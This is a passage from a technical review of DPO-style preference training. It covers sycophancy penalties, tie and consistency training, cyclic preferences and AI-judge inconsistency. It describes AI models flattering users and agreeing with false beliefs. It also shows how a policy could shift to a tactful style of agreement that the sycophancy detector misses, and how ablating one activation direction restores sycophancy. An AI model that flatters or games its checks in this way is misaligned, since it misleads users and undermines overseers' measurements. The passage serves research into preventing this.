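where $\hat r$ is DPO's implicit reward and $Z$ is the normalising constant for the corrected reward. Both answers in a pair share the $Z$ term, so it disappears from the difference, as it does in ordinary DPO. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss:

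$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \lambda\big(A(x,y_w) - A(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The only change is an offset inside the sigmoid. It is +λ if only the preferred answer agrees with the user, −λ if only the rejected answer does, and zero otherwise.

Adding λ in favour of an agreeing answer makes the policy agree less because the offset accounts for the raters' liking for agreement, so the policy doesn't have to. With λ = 0.405, the formula predicts that agreement wins 60% of the votes even when the margin is zero. This matches the labels, so the margin stays at zero and the policy keeps agreeing 20% of the time. AuxDPO also adds offsets to the scores, but it learns them during training, whereas here a separate agreement detector sets them.

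When there are only two answers, λ equals the log-odds of the vote, whatever the value of β. The win rates for inappropriate agreement in the Meta audit suggest penalties of roughly 0.32 for HH-RLHF and 0.20 for Chatbot Arena.

The formula gives no penalty for Olmo 3's preference data, because the labels already favour correction. The penalty that Fel and colleagues added during Olmo 3's DPO stage worked, but it acted on the model's internal representations and did not depend on finding agreement in the answers.

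### When the detector makes mistakes

Both versions of the penalty require a way to calculate $A$. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, a small classifier or a linear probe (a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations). They expect any of these to make mistakes, because users often only imply their beliefs and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement.

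In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new answers and earns more reward for agreement that the detector misses, so training can find and exploit the detector's weaknesses. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so it can't find new ones that the detector misses. But the policy still learns from the mistakes in the dataset, and a low β amplifies them.

Suppose the detector misses the most tactful 5% of agreeing answers, which make up 1% of all the reference policy's answers. The penalty cancels the raters' bias towards the other agreeing answers, but the missed ones still become 58 times more likely relative to corrections. At the optimum, the policy agrees 49% of the time instead of 20%, mostly in the tactful style. Agreement as measured by the detector would still fall, because the detector can't recognise that style.

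The detector can also flag responses that are not sycophantic. If it mistakes polite corrections for agreement, the penalty makes them rarer and leaves the blunt ones. If it applies the penalty when the user is right, the odds of the model confirming a true belief fall by a factor of 58. Developers would have to check both the detector and the trained model against human judgements not used in training.

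### Training on ties

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) treat sycophancy as one case of a model learning spurious correlations. They divide an answer's features into causal ones, which determine how good it is, and spurious ones, which only correlate with good answers in the training data. They calculate how much weight DPO gives to the spurious features, assuming that margins are small and that the policy's log-probabilities are weighted sums of the features.

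With one feature of each kind, scaled so that the squared difference between the two answers averages one, their solution for the spurious weight reduces to

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the average amount by which the preferred answer exceeds the rejected one in the spurious feature, $\mu_c$ is the same average for the causal feature, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two differences. The formula does not include the number of labels, so collecting more data of the same kind leaves the weight unchanged.

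Moya and colleagues describe a non-zero spurious weight as the generic result, but if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend only on the causal feature, then $\mu_s = \rho\mu_c$ and the spurious weight is zero. DPO therefore rewards agreement only if agreement helps to predict the label beyond what the causal features predict. This can happen because raters like agreement, or because the model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, in which case agreement is a useful stand-in for accuracy as long as most users are right.

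One remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, with each answer labelled as preferred half of the time. For a margin $m$ between the two answers, the average loss on a tie is $-\frac{1}{2}[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)]$, which is lowest at $m = 0$. If the model has learned to prefer one of the answers, training on the tie moves the margin back towards zero. Because the answers have the same causal features, this changes the weights on the spurious ones. The changes stop once the model is indifferent, whereas pairs in which the answer that corrects the user is always preferred keep increasing the margin in its favour.

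The size of the push is proportional to $\tanh(|m|/2)$, so a tie between answers that the model already scores equally has no effect. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this to choose ties. They train a model with ordinary DPO, measure its margin on every candidate tie, keep the ties with the largest margins, and retrain from scratch with those ties included. The method doesn't require a list of the spurious features.

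They tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating mattered, while seven other details, such as the building's age, were only correlated with good hotels, and the test reversed that correlation. The model picked the better hotel 92.1% of the time with 500 ties chosen by margin, against 74.6% with 500 chosen at random. In a second task, safe answers usually contained more emojis during training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with ties chosen by margin and 59.3% with random ones.

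Neither task involves agreeing with a user, and good ties for sycophancy are harder to make because changing an answer from correcting a user's false belief to agreeing with it also makes the answer less accurate. One possible tie is a pair of equally wrong answers, only one of which the user suggested. Another is the same correct answer with and without a sentence of praise. *Selective Tie Learning* assumes that a pool of reliable ties already exists and leaves their construction to future work.

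### Consistency training

For the DPO pairs made from clean and biased prompts, the natural target is the answer the model would have given without the user's suggestion. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) trains towards that target without preference labels.

They start with two copies of a model and freeze one of them. The trainable copy sees a question together with a wrong suggestion and writes an answer. The frozen copy sees the question alone and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. Training reduces the gap

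$$\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{biased}}) - \log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{clean}})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the trainable copy and $\pi_T$ the frozen one. Averaged over the trainable copy's own answers, this gap is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it reaches zero when the suggestion no longer makes a difference. The optimum is the same as that of DPO on clean and biased pairs at β = 1. No exponent can push the policy past it, so this method has no built-in reason to make a model avoid the user's suggestions.

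The researchers trained three models on 14,222 pairs of prompts. On average, the rate at which the models gave the wrong answer the user had suggested fell from 15.4% to 8.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on the frozen model's answers lowered it only to 11.2%. Models also make some of these mistakes when the user suggests nothing, and after consistency training the suggestion added only one to three percentage points to the error rate.

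Consistency training also preserved general abilities better than supervised fine-tuning. gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 percentage points on three benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning, but no more than about 7 after consistency training. Han and colleagues did not compare their method with DPO, so it is unknown whether it works better than correction pairs. It requires new answers throughout training, which takes more compute than using DPO's fixed pairs, and it can't improve a model that gets the clean question wrong. Their sycophancy measures also don't cover users who supply good evidence. A model that has learned to disregard users' suggestions might fail that test, as some of the models trained by Ma and colleagues did.

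### Whether the tendency survives

A model that DPO has trained to stop agreeing with users may easily start again. In theory, DPO rescales the reference policy's probabilities, which makes agreeing answers rarer but doesn't remove them unless the labels against them are unanimous. If a more forceful user or further training then multiplies the odds of agreement by the inverse factor, those answers become as common as before.

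A small experiment on a personal blog, *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, gives some evidence for this. Its author fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to flatter users, which raised its sycophancy score from 0.256 to 0.467, then used DPO to lower the score to 0.268. When trained to flatter again, the DPO-trained model became more sycophantic within five steps than the original Qwen3-8B had after 50. But the retraining appears to have reused the original flattery examples, so the model may have learned quickly because it had already seen them.

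The author also trained a linear probe to predict sycophantic answers from the flattering model's activations. The probe scored 0.677 on the repaired model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.611 on the original model, which had never learned to flatter, so only a faint trace of the sycophancy remained after DPO.

Pandey ran a more careful test on the Mistral and Gemma models trained with correction pairs. A probe trained to detect sycophancy from a model's activations could also detect false statements. Its accuracy at detecting false statements barely changed after DPO, moving by less than 0.026 on the same scale. In a control run where DPO used neutral pairs, it moved by less than 0.002. Pandey concludes that the training changed the models' behaviour but not the underlying mechanism.

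These attention heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong, which is different from a tendency to agree. A model needs this signal to correct anyone. When Pandey silenced the heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements stayed about the same. An honest model should keep these heads, so their presence after DPO doesn't show that DPO merely hid the sycophancy.

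Pandey's comparison of two releases of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model is more worrying. Sycophancy fell from 39% in version 3.1 to 3.5% in version 3.3, which has the same base weights but newer post-training. Yet removing one direction from the internal activations raised sycophancy by 27 percentage points in the newer version, compared with 10.5 in the older one. Someone with access to the weights could therefore undo much of the improvement. To find out whether ordinary fine-tuning would undo it as easily, researchers would need a relearning test on flattering examples that neither model had seen.

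## What DPO does with preferences that run in circles

Delta learning taught Olmo 3 something its developers didn't want, but its labels fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With circular preferences, by contrast, no set of scores can reproduce all the labels, even if every label correctly records what people prefer. DPO still produces a policy, but that policy can depend on how often annotators happened to compare each pair.

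### Why scores can't reproduce a cycle

Take any three answers and add the score gaps going round the triangle:

$$\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)+\big(r(B)-r(C)\big)+\big(r(C)-r(A)\big)=0$$

The score gaps around any triangle of answers sum to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Under Bradley-Terry, each gap equals the log-odds of a win, so the log-odds must also sum to zero. But if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, the three log-odds are each 2.20 and sum to 6.59. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a theoretical paper on preference learning, acknowledges that its analysis shares this limit with DPO, because both assume one scoring function for all answers.

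Preferences can also break the rule without being circular. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, the order is consistent, but the log-odds sum to 0.405 + 0.405 − 0.405 = 0.405 instead of zero.

### Measuring the misfit

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues turn this sum into a measure of how badly a set of preferences violates the model. Let $f(y,y')$ be the log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$. The curl of three answers is

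$$\mathrm{curl}(y_1,y_2,y_3) = f(y_1,y_2)+f(y_2,y_3)+f(y_3,y_1)$$

and the triangle-curl $\mathcal I$ is the average of its square over prompts and over three answers drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. Squaring stops clockwise and anticlockwise cycles from cancelling. Provided that no win rate is exactly 0% or 100%, the triangle-curl is zero if and only if the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.

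The cancellation above proves one direction. For the other, suppose every curl is zero. Pick any answer $y_0$ and give each answer $y$ the score $f(y,y_0)$. The log-odds around the triangle of $y$, $y'$ and $y_0$ sum to zero, so the score of $y$ minus the score of $y'$ is exactly $f(y,y')$.

The triangle-curl also limits how well DPO can do. Excess loss here means the DPO loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, including one that treats every pair separately. For any class of score functions $s$, Wills and colleagues prove that the smallest excess loss is at most

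$$\frac18\,\inf_{s}\,\mathbb E\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta_{s^*})^2\big]+\frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal I$$

where $\Delta_s$ is the score gap for a pair and $s^*$ gives each answer its average log-odds against a random opponent. The first term measures how closely the model can approximate those ideal scores. The second doesn't depend on the model at all.

The 24 has a simple origin. The logistic loss has a curvature of at most 1/4, so getting the log-odds wrong by $e$ costs at most $e^2/8$. The scores $s^*$ are the best in the least-squares sense, and the average squared error they leave is $\mathcal I/3$. For three answers that annotators compare equally often, this means an error of a third of the curl on every pair, and a cost of at most $\mathrm{curl}^2/72$ per comparison. The table compares that limit with the exact figure, in nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones):

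| True win rates: A over B, B over C, A over C | Curl | Rates DPO predicts | Excess loss | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 69% | 0 | 60%, 60%, 69% | 0 | 0 |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 0.41 | 57%, 57%, 63% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 90%, 90%, 10% | 6.59 | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.37 | 0.60 |

The mild violation adds almost nothing to the loss, and DPO still ranks the answers correctly. With the cycle, DPO predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning in every comparison. Its loss is 0.69, compared with 0.33 for a predictor that uses the three win rates, so the cycle accounts for more than half of the total loss. None of these numbers depends on β.

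The excess loss also has a lower limit of $\delta^2\mathcal I/6$ if all true and predicted win rates lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. For the 90% cycle, this is only about 0.02 nats per comparison. The limit is loose partly because the proof replaces $\delta(1-\delta)$ with the smaller $\delta^2$, and keeping the original factor raises it to 0.22. Neither limit can yet be used as a test on real data, since Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from labels to future work.

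### Why a larger model does not help

A larger network can approximate the ideal scores more closely, which shrinks the first term of the upper limit towards zero but does not affect the second. Wills and colleagues prove both results for standard feed-forward networks. They also show that the lower limit holds for a network of any size, but for this they have to cap the scores and assume that no win rate comes too close to 0% or 100%.

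DPO gives each answer a single score, its log-probability ratio, and predicts the preference between two answers from the difference in their scores. However capable the network is, A's score is the same whether A is compared with B or with C. So if DPO predicts that A is preferred to B and C is preferred to A, it must also predict that C is preferred to B.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that a richer model can be worse. They split the excess loss into two parts. The first comes from answers that the model's internal representation doesn't distinguish, and the second from preferences that no scores can fit even when the representation does distinguish the answers. A finer representation shrinks the first part but raises their lower bound on the second, because it exposes more cycles. They extend the analysis to DPO.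 On real data (ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers), the total excess loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

Their own example suggests a less alarming reading. Three answers form a cycle with win rates of two-thirds, and annotators compare all pairs equally often. A coarse representation can't distinguish the first answer from the third, while a fine one distinguishes all three. With either representation, the best scores for the three answers are equal and the excess loss is 0.057 nats per comparison. Switching from the coarse representation to the fine one only moves all of that loss from the first part to the second.

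More generally, a finer representation can always reproduce a coarser one's scores by ignoring the extra detail. With unlimited data and a flexible enough scoring function, it therefore can't raise the floor, though it doesn't remove it either. The increases that Dong and colleagues measured presumably come from limited data or imperfect fitting.

### How the sampling plan picks the winner

When annotators compare every pair in the 90% cycle equally often, each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are all equal. DPO then multiplies every reference probability by the same factor, which leaves the reference policy unchanged. That seems reasonable, since the three answers are tied overall.

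Now suppose annotators compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs. This happens, for instance, if the model that supplies the answers writes A and B 40% of the time each and C 20% of the time. Nobody's preferences have changed. But A now meets the opponent it beats more often than the one it loses to, and wins 63% of its comparisons, against 50% for C and 37% for B. DPO has to match these totals. With scores of $a$ for A, $-a$ for B and 0 for C, the condition for A is

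$$2\,\sigma(2a)+\sigma(a) = 2\times 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9$$

which gives $a = 0.33$. The conditions for B and C then hold automatically. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, A's score gap over C becomes odds of $e^{3.3}$, about 27 to 1, and the policy writes A 96% of the time. Doubling a different pair produces a different winner:

| Pair compared twice as often | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
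| A and B | 96.3% | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| B and C | 3.6% | 96.3% | 0.1% |
| C and A | 0.1% | 3.6% | 96.3% |

The trained policy shows no sign of the cycle. Anyone who inspected it would conclude that people strongly prefer A, although they choose C over A 90% of the time. The cycle is also hard to detect from the loss, since the excess loss falls only from 0.37 to 0.34 nats as the policy moves from an even split to near-certainty.

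Even if annotators compare A with B only 10% more often than the other pairs, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces A 51% of the time, C 31% and B 19%. The reference policy can still outweigh the effect of uneven sampling. Doubling the A–B comparisons multiplies the odds of A over B by about 730, but if the reference policy favours B by 10,000 to 1, the optimal policy still favours B.

DPO ranks the answers A, C, B, which contradicts two of the three majorities and gives a reward accuracy of 50%. The best available order is A, B, C, which would contradict only one majority and reach 70%. DPO puts B last because its loss favours scores that match each answer's overall win rate, and B's win rate is the lowest.

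*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), a statistics paper, describes how a scoring model fitted to intransitive comparisons tends towards the best transitive approximation. The problem is that "best" means closest on the comparisons annotators made.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that this dependence on the sampling plan disappears if and only if the Bradley-Terry model holds. If a plan uses almost all its comparisons on a single pair, DPO must match that pair's win rate almost exactly. An optimum that stayed the same under every plan would therefore have to match every pair's win rate, which is possible only if scores can reproduce all the win rates, as Bradley-Terry assumes. Collecting more labels under the same plan doesn't remove the dependence, since the result already assumes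 unlimited labels.

Most DPO datasets contain one pair per prompt, so a full triangle rarely appears for a single prompt. The examples still apply if A, B and C stand for kinds of answer, such as thorough, brief and friendly. A network that learns a general score for each kind will combine comparisons from thousands of prompts, and the mix of pairs in the dataset will determine which kind scores highest.

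### An answer can win every vote and still lose

The sampling plan also matters for preferences that contain no cycle. Suppose A beats B 58% of the time and C 58% of the time, while B beats C 92% of the time. A wins both of its contests, so it is the Condorcet winner in voting theory. Yet with equal sampling, B has the higher average win rate because it beats C so often. DPO gives B a score 0.26 above A's, and with a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the policy produces B 93% of the time and A 7%.

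This is how the Borda count works. On each ballot, this voting rule gives an answer one point for every rival ranked below it. Holliday and colleagues restate a known theorem: if every annotator ranks all the answers and the reference policy is uniform, DPO orders the answers by their Borda scores, whatever the value of β. Supporters of the Borda count will accept B's victory because B has broad support and A's wins are narrow. But adding or removing a weak answer such as C can change which of the others wins under the Borda count, and in DPO the developer decides which weak answers go into the comparisons.

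Chen, He and colleagues work mainly with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO with a squared loss, because its optimum has an explicit formula. IPO multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{w/\beta}$, where $w$ is the answer's average win rate against opponents from the sampling distribution. They prove that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first in every case. For some transitive preferences, the choice of sampling distribution can put the best answer in any position except last. There are also transitive preferences for which no sampling distribution that includes every answer produces the right order.

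Tailoring the sampling distribution to the preferences can give better results. If most of the sampled answers are the Condorcet winner, every other answer's score depends mainly on its comparison with that winner, which it loses. Chen, He and colleagues prove that such a distribution always exists for IPO. The approach also works for DPO in the example above. When A makes up 80% of the sampled answers and B and C 10% each, the optimal policy produces A 82% of the time instead of 7%. For cycles, they prove a similar result about the smallest group of answers whose members all beat every answer outside it. Some sampling distribution ranks the whole group above the rest, but it can't determine which of its members should win.

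The developer has to know which answer is the winner to sample it more often. Chen, He and colleagues suggest that a well-trained model will tend to write the better answers anyway. That may often be true, but a model that already writes B most of the time would supply the wrong sample.

These reversals don't happen with strongly transitive preferences, which are common. Preferences are strongly transitive if the answers can be ranked so that, for any three, the first beats the third at least as often as it beats the second, and at least as often as the second beats the third. The set in which all win rates are 60% is strongly transitive, but the set with the 92% win rate isn't. IPO ranks answers correctly for strongly transitive preferences under any sampling distribution. The same argument works for DPO, because each answer's average win rate is at least as high as the next one's, whichever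 answers they are compared with. Sampling can still change the size of the gaps between answers, and a low β magnifies those changes.

Under IPO, the policy still depends on how comparisons are sampled. In the 90% cycle with extra A–B comparisons, IPO at β = 0.1 produces A 61% of the time, which is milder than DPO's 96% but still an artefact of the sampling plan. IPO's optimum shifts with the sampling distribution even when the preferences fit Bradley-Terry, whereas DPO's does not. Chen, He and colleagues show that sampling the preferred answers more often can widen the gaps between the top answers under IPO. They also state, for all preferences, that more even sampling narrows the gaps on average under DPO. This can't be true when preferences fit Bradley-Terry, because their own theorem shows that sampling doesn't change DPO's optimum in that case.

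### When the model supplies its own comparisons

Many developers train in rounds. The current model writes new answers, annotators or a judge compare them, and DPO trains the next model on the result. Chen, He and colleagues study how two settings affect this process over many rounds. The first, λ, is the share of answers sampled from the current policy; the rest come from a fixed source. The second, α, sets how closely the reference policy follows the current one. At α = 0 the reference never changes, and at α = 1 the developer replaces it every round.

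With cyclic preferences, this loop can cycle through the same policies forever, even though each policy is optimal for its own round of data. Suppose the reference stays uniform, β = 0.1, and half of each round's answers come from the current policy and half evenly from A, B and C. If the current policy always writes A, A makes up two-thirds of the sampled answers. C beats A 90% of the time, so C gets the highest score, and the next policy writes C 99.99% of the time. The next round favours B, which beats C, and the one after that returns to A.

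Chen, He and colleagues derive the point at which this starts. In a three-answer cycle where each answer beats the next with probability $\frac12 + a$, and the reference and the fixed source are both uniform, the even split is a resting point for DPO. It is unstable when

$$\alpha^2+\frac{16\,a^2\lambda^2}{3\,\beta^2} > 1$$

For IPO the 16 becomes a 1. The sigmoid has a slope of only 1/4 at zero, so DPO's scores must move four times as far as the win rates they match, while IPO uses the win rates directly. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, the tipping points are:

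| Each answer beats the next | DPO unstable when λ exceeds | IPO unstable when λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 43% | never |
| 90% of the time | 11% | 43% |

If the developer replaces the reference every round, any amount of sampling from the current policy makes both methods unstable. But with a fixed reference and β = 1, DPO's even split is stable for the 90% cycle even when every answer comes from the current policy.

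They also prove that DPO converges from any starting point when λ is small enough relative to β, but the bound is very conservative. With three answers, a uniform fixed source, a fixed reference and β = 0.1, it requires the current policy to supply less than 0.3% of the answers. Between 0.3% and the 11% in the table, a policy that starts close to an even split returns to it, but the theorem doesn't cover policies that start further away.

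When preferences have a consistent order, replacing the reference every round causes a different problem, because DPO applies its multiplier again each time. A 60% majority at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by 58 in the first round and by about 190,000 over three. Chen, He and colleagues prove that the policy eventually puts all its probability on the top answer. Partly updating the reference prevents total collapse, but it weakens the constraint that keeps the policy near the original reference. When the preferences fit Bradley-Terry, the long-run policy is the same as after a single round with β multiplied by $1-\alpha$, so a reference that moves halfway each round has the same effect as halving β.

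### Simulations on human ratings

To see whether realistic preferences behave like this, Chen, He and colleagues used HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people rated 35,331 answers separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They formed 7,497 sets of four answers to the same prompt. For each pair in a set, they picked one of the five qualities at random and used a sigmoid to convert the difference in ratings into a win rate. They kept only the 118 sets that contained a cycle and the 4,924 that were strongly transitive. The cycles come from switching criteria between pairs, so the count doesn't measure how often people's actual preferences are circular.

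They then computed the optimal policy over the four answers for 3,000 rounds, starting from an even split. With IPO, the oscillations across the 118 cyclic sets grew stronger on average as either α or the ratio λ/β increased. Some sets needed much higher values than others before the policy oscillated visibly. On the strongly transitive sets, increasing either setting drove the policy towards a single answer.

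For one set of four answers, three of which form a cycle with win rates of 73%, they report lasting oscillations at α = 0.45 with λ/β = 8, and also at α = 0.9 with λ/β = 0.4. The first result fits the theory. The second is unexpected, because their condition for a three-answer cycle of that strength requires λ/β to exceed about 3.3 when α is 0.9. The fourth answer is unlikely to explain so large a difference, so perhaps the oscillations were slowly dying out, or the printed setting is wrong.

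DPO behaved similarly, except that α had little effect across all 118 sets. Lowering β or raising λ made the cycles stronger. On the strongly transitive sets, a low β was the main cause of collapse. The researchers also replaced the exact win rates with estimates from five simulated labels per pair. The general pattern held, but DPO became erratic at aggressive settings even when the underlying preferences had a consistent order.

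None of these experiments trained a language model. Every round moved the policy all the way to the optimum, whereas a real DPO run stops well short of it, which should dampen the oscillations. The earlier example used the 90% cycle, β = 0.1 and half of the answers from the current policy. With those settings, if each round continues training from the current policy and keeps the reference fixed, the even split becomes stable when the round covers less than about 9% of the distance to the new optimum, measured in log-odds.

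It still makes sense to collect labels on the current policy's own answers when preferences are cyclic, but the cycles make it risky to combine such labels with a low β and long training in every round. Keeping some answers from a fixed source and not updating the reference policy are the two precautions that follow most directly from the theory, and both take little extra work.

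## Where cyclic preferences come from and how common they are

These precautions are worth taking only if real preferences are cyclic often enough to cause problems. A cycle can come from one person who weighs several attributes, a group of people who are each consistent, or an AI judge whose choices are inconsistent. Researchers have measured cycles in AI judges far more often than in human preference data.

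### One person with several criteria

Someone who gives each attribute a fixed weight and adds up the results can't have cyclic preferences, because each option gets a single score. A cycle can arise only if the weights change from one pair to the next.

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky designed a set of choices to produce cyclic preferences. Participants compared five gambles, two at a time. The first paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24, and each of the others paid 25 cents less than the one before but was 1/24 more likely to pay out. The difference in probability between neighbouring gambles was hard to see, so many people chose the bigger prize. When the first gamble was paired with the last, the difference was noticeable, and the same people often chose the better odds.

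Tversky's main experiment had only eight participants, chosen from a larger group because they seemed prone to cyclic preferences, and most of them appeared to have them. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the choices with a corrected test and found a statistically significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight. Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that most data of this kind fit people whose preferences are consistent at any moment but vary from one occasion to the next. The dispute isn't settled, and *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* still cites Tversky, along with a 2018 study by Butler and Pogrebna, as evidence of intransitive human judgments.

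Answers from language models also differ in several ways at once. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes four datasets of cycles, with 216 to 363 examples each, built from UltraFeedback, which rates each answer separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The answers in each example form a cycle if the criterion changes between pairs, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beats C on helpfulness. The datasets show that a judge who switched criteria could have cyclic preferences, but not that annotators actually switch.

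### Consistent people with circular majorities

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the 18th century that a group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose three annotators rank three answers:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | B | C |
| Annotator 2 | B | C | A |
| Annotator 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each answer beats the next by two votes to one.

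If each person in a group has consistent preferences, the group's win rates in a balanced cycle can't exceed 67%. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the three win rates can't add up to more than two. The limit also holds if each annotator fits the Bradley-Terry model, because such an annotator behaves like someone who draws a ranking at random for each comparison.

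The 90% cycle in the previous section exceeds this limit, so it could come only from people or judges who contradict themselves. A 67% cycle distorts the trained model's output less. If annotators compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs, a model trained by DPO with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy produces A 75% of the time, compared with 96% for the 90% cycle.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that if at least three annotators each rank every answer, the probability of at least one circular majority approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

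Comparing more answers makes at least one cycle more likely, even if the share of cyclic triples stays the same. If three annotators rank three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a cyclic majority preference. Sixteen answers contain 560 triples, so about 31 of them will be cyclic on average, and at least one cycle is very likely.

The theorem also covers cycles that come from sampling error. In Liu and colleagues' model, an annotator builds a ranking by picking answers one at a time, each with a probability proportional to its utility. The probability of ranking A above B is therefore A's share of the two answers' combined utility, which is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the long-run win rates contain no cycles. Cycles appear because a fixed panel casts a limited number of votes. If the developer wants to please exactly that panel, its cycles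 are real, but if the panel is a sample from a larger population, they would gradually disappear as more annotators were added.

### Telling a cycle from noise

Noise alone can produce a high rate of apparent cycles. Suppose preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, A beats B as often as B beats C, and each pair gets one label:

| A beats B, and B beats C | A beats C | Triples that look cyclic |
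|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 22% |
| 80% | 94% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 2.0% |

Adding more labels reduces circular majorities only slowly. In the 60% row, about 4% of triples would still show one with 25 labels on every pair. The direction of the cycle is a better clue to whether noise caused it. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds around a triangle multiply to one, so independent labels produce clockwise and anticlockwise cycles equally often. If repeated labels for the same three answers keep producing cycles in one direction, noise can't explain them.

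Few human datasets allow this check, because it requires repeated labels on all three pairs. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collected 1.3 million human choices between long answers to about 300,000 questions, but tested only AI judges for cycles. Chen, He and colleagues found cycles in HelpSteer, but they produced these cycles themselves by switching between criteria.

Dong and colleagues come closer to measuring the problem in human data. In symbols, their split of the excess loss from the previous section is:

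$$\mathbb{E}\big[d_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[d_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,\hat p)\big]$$

Here $\bar p$ is the pooled win rate for a pair of answers, and $\hat p$ is the rate implied by the model's scores. The intermediate quantity $\tilde p$ is the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that have the same internal representation in the model. The second term is the error from forcing the remaining preferences into a single set of scores.

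They also prove that frequent, strong cycles set a lower bound on the second term. For three answers in a 67% cycle, this bound is 0.018 nats per comparison, about a third of the term's actual value of 0.057.

The second term grew on all three of their human datasets as the representation became finer. In two of them, joke ratings and sushi rankings, each person's preferences are consistent by construction, so the misfit must come from pooling people or from estimation error. But the term also includes misfit that involves no cycle, as with the pooled annotators in the first section. Dong and colleagues showed that people's pooled preferences don't fit one set of scores, but they did not count cycles, so how often those preferences are circular remains unknown.

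### How often AI judges contradict themselves

AI judges are easier to test because a researcher can ask them about every pair. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, three times per pair. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared trios of models on AlpacaEval's chat instructions, some close in quality and some far apart. Jahan and colleagues had each pair of long answers judged three times and took the majority verdict. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions within sets of four or five answers.

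| Study | Judge | Rate of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar (coherence of summaries) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 1.4% |
| | Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% |
| | Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% |
| Xu, Ruis and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 15.2% |

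Llama 3.1 70B has both the lowest rate in the table and one of the highest, which shows how much the rate depends on what counts as a violation. Wang and colleagues record a tie whenever the judge changes its choice after the two answers swap places, and they count contradictory ties as violations, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Most of their violations are of this kind. When they instead combined the judge's probabilities from both orders, the rate fell to 4.4%. Jahan and colleagues also report higher rates than a count over all triples would give, because they leave out triples whose first two verdicts already rule out a cycle.

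Many of these contradictions look like noise. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate is close to the 25% that coin tosses would give. GPT-4 Turbo was least consistent when all three models were similar in quality, when noise should have the most effect. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates the reliability of individual judges on summaries and finds that less reliable judges produce more cycles, with a correlation of 0.90.

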